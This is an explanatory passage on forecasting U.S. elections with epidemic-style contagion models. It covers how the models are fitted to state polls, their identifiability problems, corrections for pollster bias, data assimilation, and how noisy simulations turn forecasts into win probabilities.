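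For example, suppose 12.5% of voters in one state are undecided, and a second state has 4% of the country's adults, 45% of them Republican. If the Republican transmission rate from the second state to the first is 0.5 per day, the second state's influence raises Republican support in the first by about 0.11 percentage points a day (0.5 × 0.04 × 0.125 × 0.45).

The weights also apply within states. A state with 4% of the country's adults needs an internal transmission rate of 1.25 to have the same effect as a rate of 0.05 in a single-state country, because in the contact count its residents meet one another only in proportion to the state's share of the population. If people actually talk mostly to their neighbours, β within the state has to be larger to compensate.

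### What "transmission" covers, and why it can run one way

Volkening and colleagues use "transmission" to cover both voters persuading each other in conversation and less direct influences, including campaigning, news coverage and televised debates. They suggest that voters in one state can influence those in another through these indirect routes. If coverage of Republican campaigning in Pennsylvania appeals to undecided voters in Ohio, the model counts it as transmission from Pennsylvania's Republicans to Ohio's undecided voters.

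This influence need not be equal in both directions. For example, a candidate campaigning in Florida might appear in the news in Ohio and influence voters there (Northwestern University, 2020), but a campaign stop in Ohio might not attract the same attention in Florida. The model therefore has separate rates for Florida's influence on Ohio and Ohio's influence on Florida, and separate rates for each party.

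Statistical forecasts usually connect states through correlations, which can show that polling errors in Ohio and Pennsylvania tend to move together but have no direction. Volkening and colleagues borrowed from epidemiology largely because they wanted to estimate one-way relationships between states, which no earlier work they knew of had done.

In the conference slides *Forecasting U.S. elections using compartmental models*, Volkening, Rempala and colleagues (2019) ranked the swing states by the influence of their voters. Florida came first and Pennsylvania second for both parties in 2012 and 2016. The ranking may partly reflect size, because these are the two most populous swing states in the model and the population weights favour large states.

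### A worked example with one state

The equations are easiest to follow in a single isolated state, where the population weight is 1. Suppose that 42% of voters are Democrats, 44% are Republicans and 14% are undecided. For illustration, both parties have a transmission rate of 0.05 per day, and turnover is 0.006 per day for Democrats and 0.0065 for Republicans, so Republicans lose supporters at a slightly higher rate.

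Dividing each equation by the party's own support gives its daily growth rate:

Democratic growth = βU − γᴰ

Republican growth = βU − γᴿ

On the first day, βU is 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%. Turnover reduces this to 0.1% growth for Democrats and 0.05% for Republicans. As both parties grow, the undecided group shrinks, and growth slows because there are fewer people left to persuade. After about two months, the undecided share settles near the average turnover rate divided by the transmission rate, 0.00625 ÷ 0.05, or 12.5%. From then on, Democrats grow by about 0.025% a day and Republicans shrink at about the same rate.

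Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes βU, which leaves a simple rule for the ratio of the two parties:

D/R at day t = (D/R at the start) × exp((γᴿ − γᴰ)t) = 0.955 × exp(0.0005t)

The ratio reaches 1 after 93 days, when the parties are tied. After 300 days it is 1.109. With 87.5% of voters committed, the Democrats then have 46.0% and the Republicans 41.5%, so a Republican lead of 2 points has become a Democratic lead of about 4.5 points.

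The whole reversal comes from the small difference in turnover. If both parties had a turnover rate of 0.006 per day, the Republicans would still be ahead by about 2 points on day 300. A forecaster who misjudged one rate by 0.0005 would therefore miss the margin by more than 6 points.

### Why one party eventually disappears

If the same rates continue after the election, the Democratic lead keeps growing:

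| Time | Democratic | Undecided | Republican | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.0% | 14.0% | 44.0% | R +2.0 |
| 93 days | 43.7% | 12.5% | 43.7% | Tie |
| 300 days | 46.0% | 12.5% | 41.5% | D +4.5 |
| 4 years | 58.3% | 12.3% | 29.4% | D +29 |
| 25 years | 87.0% | 12.0% | 0.9% | D +86 |

The Republicans shrink toward zero, as the weaker party generally does in this model. The equations have the same form as those for two strains of a disease competing for susceptible people. *Extinction time for the weaker of two competing SIS epidemics* (Lopes and Luczak, 2018) describes the general result, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. The strain with the higher basic reproduction number drives out the other, even if its advantage is slight. In the example, this number is 0.05 ÷ 0.006, or 8.3, for the Democrats and 0.05 ÷ 0.0065, or 7.7, for the Republicans.

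Republicans need at least 13% of the state to be undecided to replace the supporters they lose, while Democrats need only 12%. As the winning party, the Democrats reduce the undecided share below 13%, and the Republicans then lose supporters faster than they gain them.

Lopes and Luczak also worked out how long the weaker strain survives when infections and recoveries happen at random. The time depends on the logarithm of the population. For a state of 5 million voters with the example's rates, their formula gives an average of about 73 years until no Republicans remain.

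The useful part of the calculation is the path before exclusion, because American parties don't vanish from states as they do in the bottom rows of the table. The undecided share settles within weeks, but the balance between the parties changes over years, and a campaign ends long before that balance settles. The forecast therefore depends on where support starts and how fast it is moving, and both have to come from polls. Volkening and colleagues estimate a new set of rates for every election from about a year of state polls.

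### What changes when states are linked

In an isolated state, a party recruits in proportion to its support, so it recruits fewer people as it shrinks. If states are linked, so that Republicans in Pennsylvania can persuade undecided Ohioans, the party keeps gaining recruits in Ohio even when it has few supporters left there. A change in Pennsylvania can also shift support in Ohio, even if Ohio's own rates stay the same.

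Ye, Anderson and Liu (2021), in *Convergence and Equilibria Analysis of a Networked Bivirus Epidemic Model*, studied two viruses competing in linked populations, using equations of the same form as the contagion model's. They showed that when both viruses could survive alone, linking the populations allows several long-run outcomes. One virus may eliminate the other in every population regardless of the starting point, the winner may depend on how many people each virus has infected at the start, or both may survive.

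In one example with two populations, the first virus settles at 46% of one population and 51% of the other, while the second virus settles at 17% and 9%. The second virus spreads more easily than the first within one population and less easily within the other. A political equivalent would be two linked states, each more receptive to a different party.

Ye and colleagues proved that if every population can influence every other, directly or through a chain of others, a virus that survives in one population in the long run survives in all of them. For elections, this means that neither party could die out in one state while lasting in another.

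Disease can also spread between places because people move, which Doumatè, Issa and Salako (2023) analysed in *Competition-exclusion and coexistence in a two-strain SIS epidemic model in patchy environments*. They too found that both strains could survive or one could drive out the other, depending on the conditions. Their results don't transfer directly to the contagion model, in which voters influence people in other states but don't move between states.

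Linking the states therefore removes the certainty that one party will disappear, but the model's long-run outcome still isn't a useful forecast. Linking them also makes the model much harder to estimate, because a model with M regions has 2M² transmission rates and 2M turnover rates. The presidential version needs 420 rates, even though the modellers limit it to 14 regions by combining the safe states into two superstates.

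### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes uniform mixing, in which any voter is equally likely to interact with any other voter in the country. Volkening and colleagues call this unrealistic, noting that celebrities who encouraged people to vote in 2018 reached far more people than an ordinary voter could. People also tend to associate with those who share their politics. If most of a state's undecided voters live in heavily Democratic cities, the product of U and R overstates their contact with Republicans. A lower Republican transmission rate can correct for this on average, but the model applies the same rate across the whole state.

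The rates also stay constant throughout the campaign, so in the one-state example the ratio of Democrats to Republicans can only rise. If the two transmission rates differ, the ratio can change direction while the undecided share is adjusting, but the lead can't keep swinging back and forth. Volkening and colleagues suggest that rates that vary over time could produce such swings. Linking the states is unlikely to produce lasting swings, because Ye and colleagues proved that solutions of the linked equations approach constant values for almost all rates and starting points.

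Constant rates cause a more practical problem when a one-time event changes support. Suppose a scandal lowers Republican support by 2 points in May and then has no further effect. A model with constant rates can only represent the loss as part of a gradual decline, which it will tend to continue until November. A plain random walk wouldn't extend the decline.

A third simplification is that nobody switches directly between the parties, so a Republican must become undecided before becoming a Democrat. This has little effect on the totals, because people can pass through the undecided group without changing its size. In the example, the undecided share stays near 12.5% for most of the campaign while the Democrats gain on the Republicans.

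It matters more if the rates are supposed to describe real people. With the example's rates, about one in ten committed voters would be undecided 30 days later, and nearly 4% would have switched to the other party. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that fewer than 2% of a repeatedly surveyed panel of Xbox users changed their vote preference in the final month of the 2012 campaign.

Much lower rates can produce the same forecast, however. If the transmission rate is 0.005 and turnover is 0.000375 for Democrats and 0.000875 for Republicans, the Democrats still lead by about 4.5 points on day 300. At these rates, fewer than 2% of committed voters have changed their answer after 30 days. Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they measure only the net change and reveal little about how many individuals changed their minds. This may help explain why the 2019 slides by Volkening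 and colleagues show high transmission rates together with high turnover, since raising both can leave the totals almost unchanged.

The Xbox study also found that two thirds of the apparent swings in the polls came from changes in who answered the survey. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, similarly found that campaign events changed the make-up of daily samples more than they changed people's intentions. If Republicans stop answering polls for a few weeks after a bad debate, the contagion model can't detect this. It treats the drop as Republicans becoming undecided or Democrats winning people over, and its rates change accordingly. *The Economist*'s 2020 model, by contrast, adjusts for this kind of nonresponse.

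The model counts anyone still undecided on Election Day as a minor-party voter. In the example that is 12.5% of the electorate, far more than minor parties usually receive. This produces the same margin between the two main parties as splitting the undecided voters equally between them. If the undecided voters instead split in proportion to each party's existing support, the Democratic lead would grow from 4.5 to 5.2 points. If 60% of them voted Republican and 40% Democratic, it would shrink to 2 points. FiveThirtyEight assigned most of its remaining undecided voters to the major parties, while *The Huffington Post* used them to widen its range of uncertainty.

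Volkening and colleagues kept the model this simple to find out whether a general framework, with few details specific to elections, could produce useful forecasts. They also hoped to make forecasting less mysterious and to interest more mathematicians in polling data. They don't claim that their method is the most accurate, and they acknowledge that opinions and diseases spread differently. This is a reasonable case for a first model, and it means the model should be judged mainly by its accuracy. Good forecasts would show that the simplifications do little harm to prediction, but not that voters catch opinions from one another.

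### Contagion or similarity?

When support for a party rises in one state and then in another, influence is one possible explanation, but Volkening and colleagues acknowledge that similar people may simply behave alike, or that an outside event may affect them all.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Another possible explanation is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Ian and Joey may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, in which case each might have jumped without the other. A third possibility is that the bridge was collapsing and jumping was the safest choice for both.

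Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unobserved trait affects both who becomes friends and how people behave, observations alone can't in general separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's past behaviour can help predict Ian's even without influencing it, because it reveals something about a hidden trait that Ian probably shares. Measuring all the relevant traits would solve the problem, but researchers rarely know that they have done so. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with social ties often share surroundings, which can affect them in similar ways.

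Even if Florida's polls help predict Ohio's but Ohio's don't help predict Florida's, similarity between the states could still explain the relationship. Christakis and Fowler used this kind of asymmetry to argue against similarity as the explanation in a study of obesity among friends, since similarity runs both ways. Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on a simulated network in which nobody influenced anyone and friendships depended partly on a hidden trait. People's past outcomes still predicted their friends' later ones, and more strongly in one direction than the other. This can happen when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and when the hidden trait's effect on outcomes varies with its level.

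Their proof concerns individuals in a social network, so it applies to states only by analogy. But shared causes are even harder to rule out between states, because a presidential campaign exposes all of them to the same candidates, economy and national news. Suppose a weak jobs report hurts the president's party in both Michigan and Wisconsin, but Michigan's voters react two weeks earlier. The contagion model could fit this pattern with a high transmission rate from Michigan to Wisconsin, even if no one in Wisconsin paid attention to Michigan.

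A wrong explanation may not harm a forecast. If Michigan's polls consistently move before Wisconsin's, they help predict Wisconsin's result whatever the cause. But if the next event reaches Wisconsin first, or affects only Michigan, the model will predict a change in Wisconsin that nothing would cause. The explanation also matters to a campaign deciding where to advertise. Advertising in Michigan would help in both states if opinion spreads from Michigan to Wisconsin, but only in Michigan if the two states are reacting to the same news.

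## How polls set the contagion model's parameters

Every transmission and turnover rate in the contagion model needs a value, but nobody has measured, for example, how strongly Pennsylvania's Republicans influence Ohio's undecided voters. Volkening and colleagues therefore choose the rates that make the model's curves fit the state polls as closely as possible.

### From one poll to a fitted curve

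Suppose a pollster interviewed Ohio voters from 10 to 14 October 2016 and found 44% for Hillary Clinton and 45% for Donald Trump. Volkening's team would date the poll to 12 October, the midpoint of the interviews, and count the other 11% as undecided. They don't adjust for the pollster's record, who paid for the poll, or whether it covered likely voters or all adults.

The modellers then sort the polls into 30-day bins, counting back from Election Day. The Ohio poll's midpoint is 27 days before the election, so it goes in the last bin. A forecast made on the eve of an election uses 11 bins, covering roughly January to November. Within each bin, they take a simple average of each state's polls. Florida might have dozens of polls in October and Iowa only a few, but each state ends up with one Democratic and one Republican figure per bin.

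Many states have months without polls. If Democrats average 44% in March and 47% in June with no polls in between, linear interpolation gives 45% for April and 46% for May. If a state's first poll comes in May, the May average is also used for January to April. Branstetter and colleagues added a rule that carries the last available average forward to the end of the campaign.

To fit the model, a computer starts each state at its first monthly average and runs the contagion equations with a trial set of rates. It then adds up the squared gaps between the model and the polls, over every state and every month:

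total error = Σ [(D_poll − D_model)² + (R_poll − R_model)² + (U_poll − U_model)²]

An optimisation program adjusts the rates to minimise this total. It keeps every rate at zero or above, because a negative rate would make voters flow in the wrong direction. The modellers then use the fitted rates to run the equations from 1 January to Election Day, and the levels of support on the last day give the forecast margin.

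Monthly averages remove much of the noise in individual polls, but they also understate late changes. If a candidate's margin improves by 2 points a week before the election, and polls are spread evenly over the last 30 days, the final average rises by only about half a point. FiftyPlusOne, by contrast, gives the newest polls much more weight.

Every monthly figure also has the same influence on the fit, however many polls went into it. The standard error on a candidate's share is about 1.8 points for one poll of 800 people and about 0.4 points for an average of 16 such polls. Interpolated figures, which fill in months when a state had no polls, get the same weight.

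The rules for missing months mattered more than usual in 2024. Branstetter and colleagues used only polls that matched Kamala Harris against Trump, and Joe Biden did not withdraw until late July. In any state with no such polls before July, the procedure fills in January through June with July's average. The model's rates are then fitted to half a year of data in which opinion appears not to have moved.

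### Superstates

For the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016, Volkening and colleagues individually modelled 12 states from FiveThirtyEight's list of traditional swing states. They grouped another 23 states into the Red superstate, and the remaining 15 and Washington, D.C., into the Blue superstate. A superstate's monthly figure is the average of its members' figures, weighted by voting-age population. Every member receives the superstate's forecast margin, even members with no polls of their own.

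For most Senate and governor's races, the modellers sorted the states using other forecasters' ratings, including those of the Cook Political Report and the newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball. For the 2018 governors' races, the Red superstate oddly combined Massachusetts, Maryland and Vermont with Alabama and Wyoming, because the first three had Republican governors who were likely to win again. The model treats all voters in a superstate as one population.

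The modellers don't fix the superstates' results in advance, so the equations could in principle produce a Democratic win in the Red superstate. In practice, sorting the states decides most of the presidential results, since 39 of the 51 come from superstates. The contagion model uses no fundamentals directly, but some influence it through the forecasters' judgments about which states were competitive.

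Ratings can also bring later information into an early forecast. When Volkening's team tested how early they could have forecast the 2018 Senate races, they reused the superstates from their final forecast. They had based those superstates on other forecasters' August ratings, so their forecast for 8 July relied on judgements published after that date.

### 420 rates from 308 data points

A model with M regions and T months of data has 2TM data points, one Democratic and one Republican figure per region per month. The undecided share is the remainder, so it adds no information. The number of rates, 2M² + 2M, grows much faster as regions are added. With 11 months of data, the rates outnumber the data points when there are more than ten regions.

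| Forecast | Regions | Data points | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, November 2012 | 9 | 198 | 180 |
| President, November 2012 or 2016 | 14 | 308 | 420 |
| Senate, November 2018 | 16 | 352 | 544 |
| Senate, August 2018 | 16 | 256 | 544 |
| President, with no superstates | 51 | 1,122 | 5,304 |

The data contain even less information than these counts suggest, because the first month's figures set the model's starting point and the interpolated months add nothing to what the neighbouring months contain.

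Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data of the right kind would single out one value for it. When a model has more rates than data points, many sets of rates can fit the polls equally well. Requiring that no rate be negative rules out some of these sets but can still leave many.

For example, suppose that Florida has 6% of the country's adults and Pennsylvania 4%, that Democrats have 46% support in both, and that 12.5% of Ohio's voters are undecided. If Florida's Democrats influence Ohio at a rate of 0.5 per day and Pennsylvania's have no influence, Ohio's Democrats gain about 0.17 points a day from outside the state (0.5 × 0.06 × 0.46 × 0.125). The gain is the same if Florida's Democrats have no influence and Pennsylvania's have a rate of 0.75 per day. The polls can't show which state is influencing Ohio, or whether both are.

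More polls would help less than the table suggests. Support in the swing states tends to rise and fall together, so the Florida explanation and the Pennsylvania explanation predict nearly the same curve for Ohio. Daily polls in every state would raise the number of data points into the thousands without making it much easier to choose between the two explanations. That would require polls from a period when support in Florida and Pennsylvania diverged, and the polls would have to show which of the two states Ohio followed.

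Volkening and colleagues report that if the polls come from a certain kind of random process, their estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as data accumulate. This can only happen if different rates produce different curves, but in the Ohio example different rates produce the same curve.

In each set of elections the team studied, the smallest fitted transmission rate was essentially zero, while the largest averaged about 0.56 per day. A rate near zero may mean that one state has no influence on another, or only that the program assigned the influence to a third state with similar polls. Such programs also search from an initial guess, and a different guess can change the estimates of which states influence which.

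The polls constrain the combined pull of all the states on Ohio's undecided voters, although a change in that pull can be offset by a change in turnover. They constrain much less how the pull divides among Florida, Pennsylvania and the rest. A ranking of states by influence depends on that division, so Florida's first place and Pennsylvania's second in 2012 and 2016 are weak evidence about real influence. Refitting the model from many initial guesses, or with some of the polls left out, would show whether the ranking holds. Volkening's team suggest testing how stable the rates are under other fitting methods and comparing them across years.

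This is a serious problem for learning how states affect one another, but it affects the forecast much less. In the Ohio example, both explanations give the same forecast as long as Democratic support in Florida and Pennsylvania stays equal. Even if Democratic support jumped by 2 points in Florida and didn't change in Pennsylvania, the two forecasts for Ohio's Democratic share would differ by only about 0.2 points a month later.

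A forecast made on election eve also projects the polls forward by just 15 days, from the midpoint of the last bin to the vote. In the one-state example in the previous section, a change of 0.0005 in one turnover rate moved the margin by more than 6 points over 300 days. Over 15 days, it moves the margin by about 0.3 points. Sets of rates that match the polls in the last bin will therefore give similar forecasts for Election Day, whatever they imply about influence. For a forecast made in early August, the midpoint of the last available bin is 105 days before the vote, and the same change moves the margin by about 2.3 points.

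Volkening's team posted their 2018 forecasts the day before the election. They were short of time, so they fitted the Senate rates using steps of 15 days instead of the usual 3. They had also copied some polls incorrectly. When they later corrected the data and refitted the model, it predicted the same winner in every race. This is only mildly reassuring, because a margin can change by several points without changing the winner.

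If the choice of rates hardly affects an election-eve forecast, the rule for persuasion can't add much to it either. A curve that passes close to the last polling average and is extended two weeks further will end close to that average. Any gain from modelling contagion should appear in summer forecasts, when the rates matter more but fewer polls are available to estimate them.

### Correcting for each pollster's past errors

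The original method uses polls as published. Branstetter and colleagues also developed an extended method, which shifts each poll based on the same pollster's errors in earlier elections. These errors are measured against election results, whereas the house effects in the Bayesian models are measured against other polls. The extended method can therefore offset an error that all pollsters share, if that error repeats.

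Branstetter and colleagues first had to work out who had conducted each poll. Their polls from 2004 to 2022 contained more than 1,500 pollster names. "ARG" and "American Research Group" are the same company, and Public Policy Polling had more than 55 aliases, many of which included a client's name. However, Bluegrass Data and Bluegrass Voters Coalition appear to be separate organisations. A slash between two names might separate a newspaper from the company it hired, or two pollsters working together. Branstetter and colleagues checked the names against FiveThirtyEight's list of pollsters, archived web pages and news reports, used their judgement when these were inconclusive, and ended up with 481 organisations.

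For each pollster, they calculate the average signed error over its N polls from earlier elections:

Δ = (1/N) Σ [(R_result − D_result) − (R_poll − D_poll)]

A positive Δ means the pollster has tended to overstate Democrats. Suppose a pollster's three earlier polls had the Democrat ahead by 4 points, behind by 1 and ahead by 2. The Democrat then won by 1, lost by 3 and won by 1. The polls overstated the Democrat's margin by 3, 2 and 1 points, so Δ is 2.

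Half of the correction goes to each party:

adjusted R = R + Δ/2

adjusted D = D − Δ/2

If the same pollster now finds the Democrat ahead 46% to 44%, the adjusted poll is a tie at 45%. The undecided share stays at 10%. The modellers then group the adjusted polls by month and fit the rates as before.

The average correction favoured Democrats in 2012 and 2014 and has favoured Republicans since. It was 0.7 points for 2016, 1.8 for 2022 and 2.1 for 2024, the largest so far. Its effect varies between states because different pollsters work in each. In Florida, it moved the monthly figures for the October 2012 forecast about 2 points toward Barack Obama, and those for the October 2020 forecast 1.3 points toward Trump.

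The formula treats a pollster's whole average error as a lasting lean, although some of it is chance. A poll of 800 people has a standard error of about 3.5 points on the margin, so an unlucky sample can give a pollster with only one earlier poll a correction of several points. FiftyPlusOne's formula for house effects would correct for only a sixth of the lean measured from one poll.

The correction can also treat real changes in opinion as polling error. The average includes polls taken up to 330 days before an election. If a pollster correctly found a tie in March and the Republican pulled ahead by 5 points over the summer, the formula counts a 5-point error in the Democrat's favour. The correction then shifts that pollster's next poll toward the Republican.

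Even an accurate measure of past lean may not help forecast the next election, because pollsters change their methods, often in response to their last error. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on German elections in which pollsters appeared to overcorrect each time. In their own back-tests, correcting for past lean helped in some years and hurt in others. For 2024 the correction was in the right direction, but another shift toward Republicans in 2026 would have made the polls' error larger.

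### Polls as fading momentum

*Electoral Forecasting Using a Novel Temporal Attenuation Model* (Topîrceanu, 2020) uses polls differently, based on the assumption that published polls influence voters. Each new poll adds to a candidate's momentum, which then fades until the next one, much as a capacitor charges and slowly discharges.

A candidate's momentum on day t, counting from the first poll, is

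M(t) = α(t) × f(t)

The function f(t) describes the fading. It is t^(−β) in one version of the model and e^(−βt) in the other, and a larger β means faster fading. The amplitude α changes only on days with a poll. On those days, the model multiplies the old amplitude by f(t) and adds the candidate's share in the new poll, p(t):

α(t) = α(t − 1) × f(t) + p(t)

The candidate's forecast share is their momentum divided by the total momentum of all candidates.

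Topîrceanu uses the same β for every candidate, so f(t) cancels in that division and the fading doesn't affect the forecast between polls. If a candidate leads by 3 points after one poll, the forecast lead stays at 3 points until the next poll. Unlike the contagion model, this model can't predict that a lead will grow or shrink, and its forecast is a weighted average of the polls.

The weights fall quickly. Suppose a candidate has 52% in a poll on day 0 and 49% in a poll on day 5. In the power-law version, where the published value of β is 1.1, the old amplitude keeps 17% of its weight and the forecast is 49.4%. In the exponential version, where β is 0.78, it keeps 2% and the forecast is 49.1%. By day 140, the old amplitude keeps about 0.4% in the power-law version and practically none in the exponential one. If the published equations describe the calculation exactly, a forecast late in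 the campaign nearly matches the latest poll.

Some of the published results look consistent with this. The exponential version's errors for Democrats, Republicans and other candidates totaled 4.11 points in 1968, 6.71 in 1980 and 2.42 in 1984. Gallup's errors, added up the same way, were 4.1, 6.7 and 2.4, and Topîrceanu lists Gallup as the best pollster in those years.

Over the elections from 1968 to 2016, the model's average error on the national margin was 1.7 points in the power-law version and 1.9 in the exponential one, compared with just under 2 points for the best pollsters. Simple averages of all the polls in each campaign missed by 3.6 to 4.1 points, but these are easy to beat because they give June polls as much weight as November ones. Topîrceanu also used the election results to choose β, finding the value that would have given the smallest error in each election and then using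 the average of those values to forecast the same elections. The comparison therefore isn't a true back-test, and the model's small advantage over the best pollsters is not good evidence that momentum improves a forecast.

### Correcting a simulation as polls arrive

Once Volkening's team have fitted the rates, the simulation runs from January to November without using the polls again. Weather forecasters instead use data assimilation. They run a model forward for a short time, compare it with new observations, correct its current state and run it forward again. *A Score Filter Enhanced Data Assimilation Framework for Data-Driven Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as a cycle of prediction and update steps.

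For a single quantity, such as the Democratic lead in one state, the update is

K = P ÷ (P + R)

corrected lead = predicted lead + K × (polled lead − predicted lead)

Here P is the error variance of the model's prediction, and R is the error variance of the new polls. The weight K, called the Kalman gain, follows the same precision rule that statistical forecasters use to weight polls against fundamentals.

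Suppose the contagion model predicts a Democratic lead of 3 points with a standard error of 2, and new polls show a lead of 1 point with a standard error of 3. The model's variance P is 4 and the polls' variance R is 9, so the weight on the polls, K, is 4/(4 + 9), or about 0.31. The corrected lead is 2.4 points, and its standard error falls to 1.7. The model then runs forward from 2.4 until more polls arrive.

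To model several states, forecasters can use an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many slightly different copies of the model. The spread among the copies estimates P. If the copies with higher Democratic support in Ohio also tend to have higher Democratic support in Pennsylvania, a new Ohio poll corrects the estimate for both states. *Latent Autoencoder Ensemble Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Data assimilation* (2026) lists biased estimates, loss of diversity among the copies and divergence as possible failures when the model is strongly nonlinear. If the copies become too similar, P and K shrink toward zero and new polls hardly change the forecast.

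Volkening and colleagues suggest using data assimilation to choose the model's starting values and as an alternative way to fit its rates. A filter can also update the rates during the campaign. If a scandal reduced a candidate's support in May, for example, the estimated rates could return to normal once the polls stopped moving, so the forecast would not have to extend the decline until November. The filter would not solve the identifiability problem, because the polls would still contain little information about which state influences which.

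Some statistical forecasts already work in much the same way. Jackman's random-walk model, for example, corrects its estimate of support with each new poll. Han and colleagues developed a sequential method for quickly re-running *The Economist*'s model under different assumptions, and tried it on data from 2016. A forecaster could replace the random step with the contagion equations while keeping the same polls and update rule. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the rule for how voters change their minds. This would be a cleaner test than comparing the contagion model with FiveThirtyEight, whose forecasts also adjust the polls and use different data.

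Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation*, applied the update formula to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In place of a model's prediction, they used the daily balance of tweets supporting Leave and Remain, which they corrected with 97 polls. The tweets best matched polls from 16 days later, so the researchers assumed that Twitter ran 14 days ahead of public opinion and that polls ran 2 days behind it. The combined estimate showed a strong rise in support for Leave before the vote. Even after smoothing and shifting, the correlation between tweets and polls was only about 0.25, which makes Twitter a doubtful substitute for a model's prediction.

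Recent physics-style models of the 2024 presidential election use polls more loosely. *Kinetic exchange opinion dynamics for the battleground-states in the 2024 US presidential elections* (2024) adapts equations for colliding gas molecules to the seven swing states, with parameters estimated from earlier elections and current polls. *Application of the Three-Group Model to the 2024 US Elections* (2025) simulates the average political stance of Democrats, Republicans and independents, each of which can attract or repel the others. It takes the strengths of these effects from a 2022 study that drew on opinion polls, and the group sizes from 2024 voter registrations. It doesn't use polls of the Harris–Trump race to set either. The model gives Trump 51.4% of the two-party vote, close to the actual 50.8%, but the article appeared ten months after the election. Harris wins in another of the model's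 scenarios, in which an outside influence pushes both parties' voters toward the centre.

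## How the contagion model produces win probabilities

Once fitted to the polls, the contagion model gives a single forecast margin for each state, which indicates the likely winner but not the probability of a win. To estimate that probability, Volkening and colleagues add random noise to the equations and run them thousands of times.

### From one path to 10,000

In the version that Branstetter and colleagues use, the equations become

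dDᵢ = (−γᴰᵢDᵢ + Σⱼ βᴰᵢⱼ (Nⱼ/N) UᵢDⱼ) dt + σ dWᴰᵢ

dRᵢ = (−γᴿᵢRᵢ + Σⱼ βᴿᵢⱼ (Nⱼ/N) UᵢRⱼ) dt + σ dWᴿᵢ

The terms in brackets are the turnover and transmission terms from before. Each W is a Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time whose change over t days follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t. The noise strength, σ, sets the size of the random steps and is 0.0015 for both parties in every state, so noise changes a party's support by about 0.15 percentage points on a typical day.

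A computer simulates the equations one day at a time. In the earlier one-state example, Republicans start at 44%, and turnover and transmission together add about 0.02 points on the first day. The computer draws a random number from a standard normal distribution, say −1.2, and multiplies it by 0.15 to get a loss of 0.18 points. Republicans end the day at 43.84%. The computer makes a separate draw for Democrats, counts everyone else as undecided, and repeats the process each day until Election Day. Each run uses different draws, so the final margin varies from run to run.

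Branstetter and colleagues do this 10,000 times. Their forecast margin for a state is the average of the final margins. As in the statistical simulations, a candidate's chance of winning a state or the presidency is the share of runs in which they win it. One can find the 80% range by discarding the lowest 1,000 and the highest 1,000 margins.

Northwestern University's *Disease-transmission model forecasts election outcomes* (2020) gives the presidential results of one such simulation from the month before the 2020 election. Joe Biden won 89.03% of the 10,000 runs and Donald Trump won 10.78%. The other 19 runs (0.19%) were presumably ties in the Electoral College. The decimals mean little, because the random draws alone give a probability near 89% a standard error of about 0.3 points.

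Volkening also warned that Trump could win if undecided voters, who in many states outnumbered Biden's forecast margin, turned out strongly for him. The 10,000 runs don't cover this possibility because the model always counts the remaining undecided voters as minor-party supporters.

If a state that the modellers forecast individually has no polls, they can't fit its rates, so they leave it out of the equations and give each party a 50% chance instead of simulating the race. In their early forecasts for 2020, they gave even odds for this reason in the Delaware governor's race, which the Democrat won by 21 points.

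### Where the noise strength comes from

The modellers fit the transmission and turnover rates to polls using the equations without noise, so the polls don't determine σ. Volkening and colleagues chose σ = 0.0015 because it gave ranges of roughly the same width as FiveThirtyEight's in 2016.

The contagion model's uncertainty therefore comes partly from a statistical forecast. If the two forecasts have similar margins for 2016, they will also have similar probabilities, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the contagion model measures uncertainty well. Branstetter and colleagues also use 0.0015 in their back-tests of elections from 2004 onward, although forecasters in the earlier elections could not have matched it to a 2016 forecast.

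A short calculation shows how much uncertainty this value produces. In the 2020 paper, the noise acts on the Republican and undecided shares, and Democrats get whatever is left. A random gain of 1 point for Republicans costs Democrats 1 point, so it moves the margin by 2. A random rise of 1 point in the undecided share also costs Democrats 1 point, but leaves Republicans where they were, so it moves the margin by 1. Ignoring turnover and transmission, the standard deviation of the margin after T days is

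σ × √((2² + 1²) × T) = 0.0015 × √(5 × 308) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 points. The 308 days run from 1 January to an election on 8 November, with every month treated as 30 days long. The middle 80% of a normal curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the centre, which gives a range about 15 points wide. This matches the width that Volkening and colleagues report.

In Branstetter and colleagues' published equations, the noise acts on the Democratic and Republican shares instead. A random 1-point Republican gain now comes from the undecided group and moves the margin by only 1 point. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.0015 × √(2 × 308), or 3.7 points, and an 80% range of about 9.5 points. Keeping the original width would have required a σ of about 0.0024.

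If each paper's equations match its code, a 3-point lead gives a 70% chance of winning in the first version and 79% in the second, even with the same polls and the same rule for persuasion. But Branstetter and colleagues say their method follows the earlier one, so the difference may lie only in how they wrote down the equations. In late October 2024, their 80% ranges still included wins by either party in most swing states.

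Turnover and transmission can also change the width of the forecast range. They have little effect in a close race in a single isolated state, because the equations pull the undecided share back toward its usual level but have no such effect on the margin, so a chance gain in January lasts until November. If a state's parties recruit mostly through the influence of other states, turnover gradually reduces that gain. With a turnover rate of 0.006 per day and steady support elsewhere, this would cut the 5.9-point standard deviation to about 3. Since the reported ranges are about 15 points wide, the effect was probably weak in the fitted model.

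### Correlated noise and Trump's chances in 2016

Volkening and colleagues ran their 2016 forecast with two kinds of noise. Trump won the presidency in about 5% of runs when the random steps in each state were independent, and in about 21% when they correlated the steps according to the states' demographics. Correlating the steps has little effect on each state's own margin and range, so almost all of the difference comes from how often the states moved together.

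To set the correlations, the modellers use a version of the Jaccard index, a measure of similarity. For two states i and j,

Jᵢⱼ = min(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ÷ max(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

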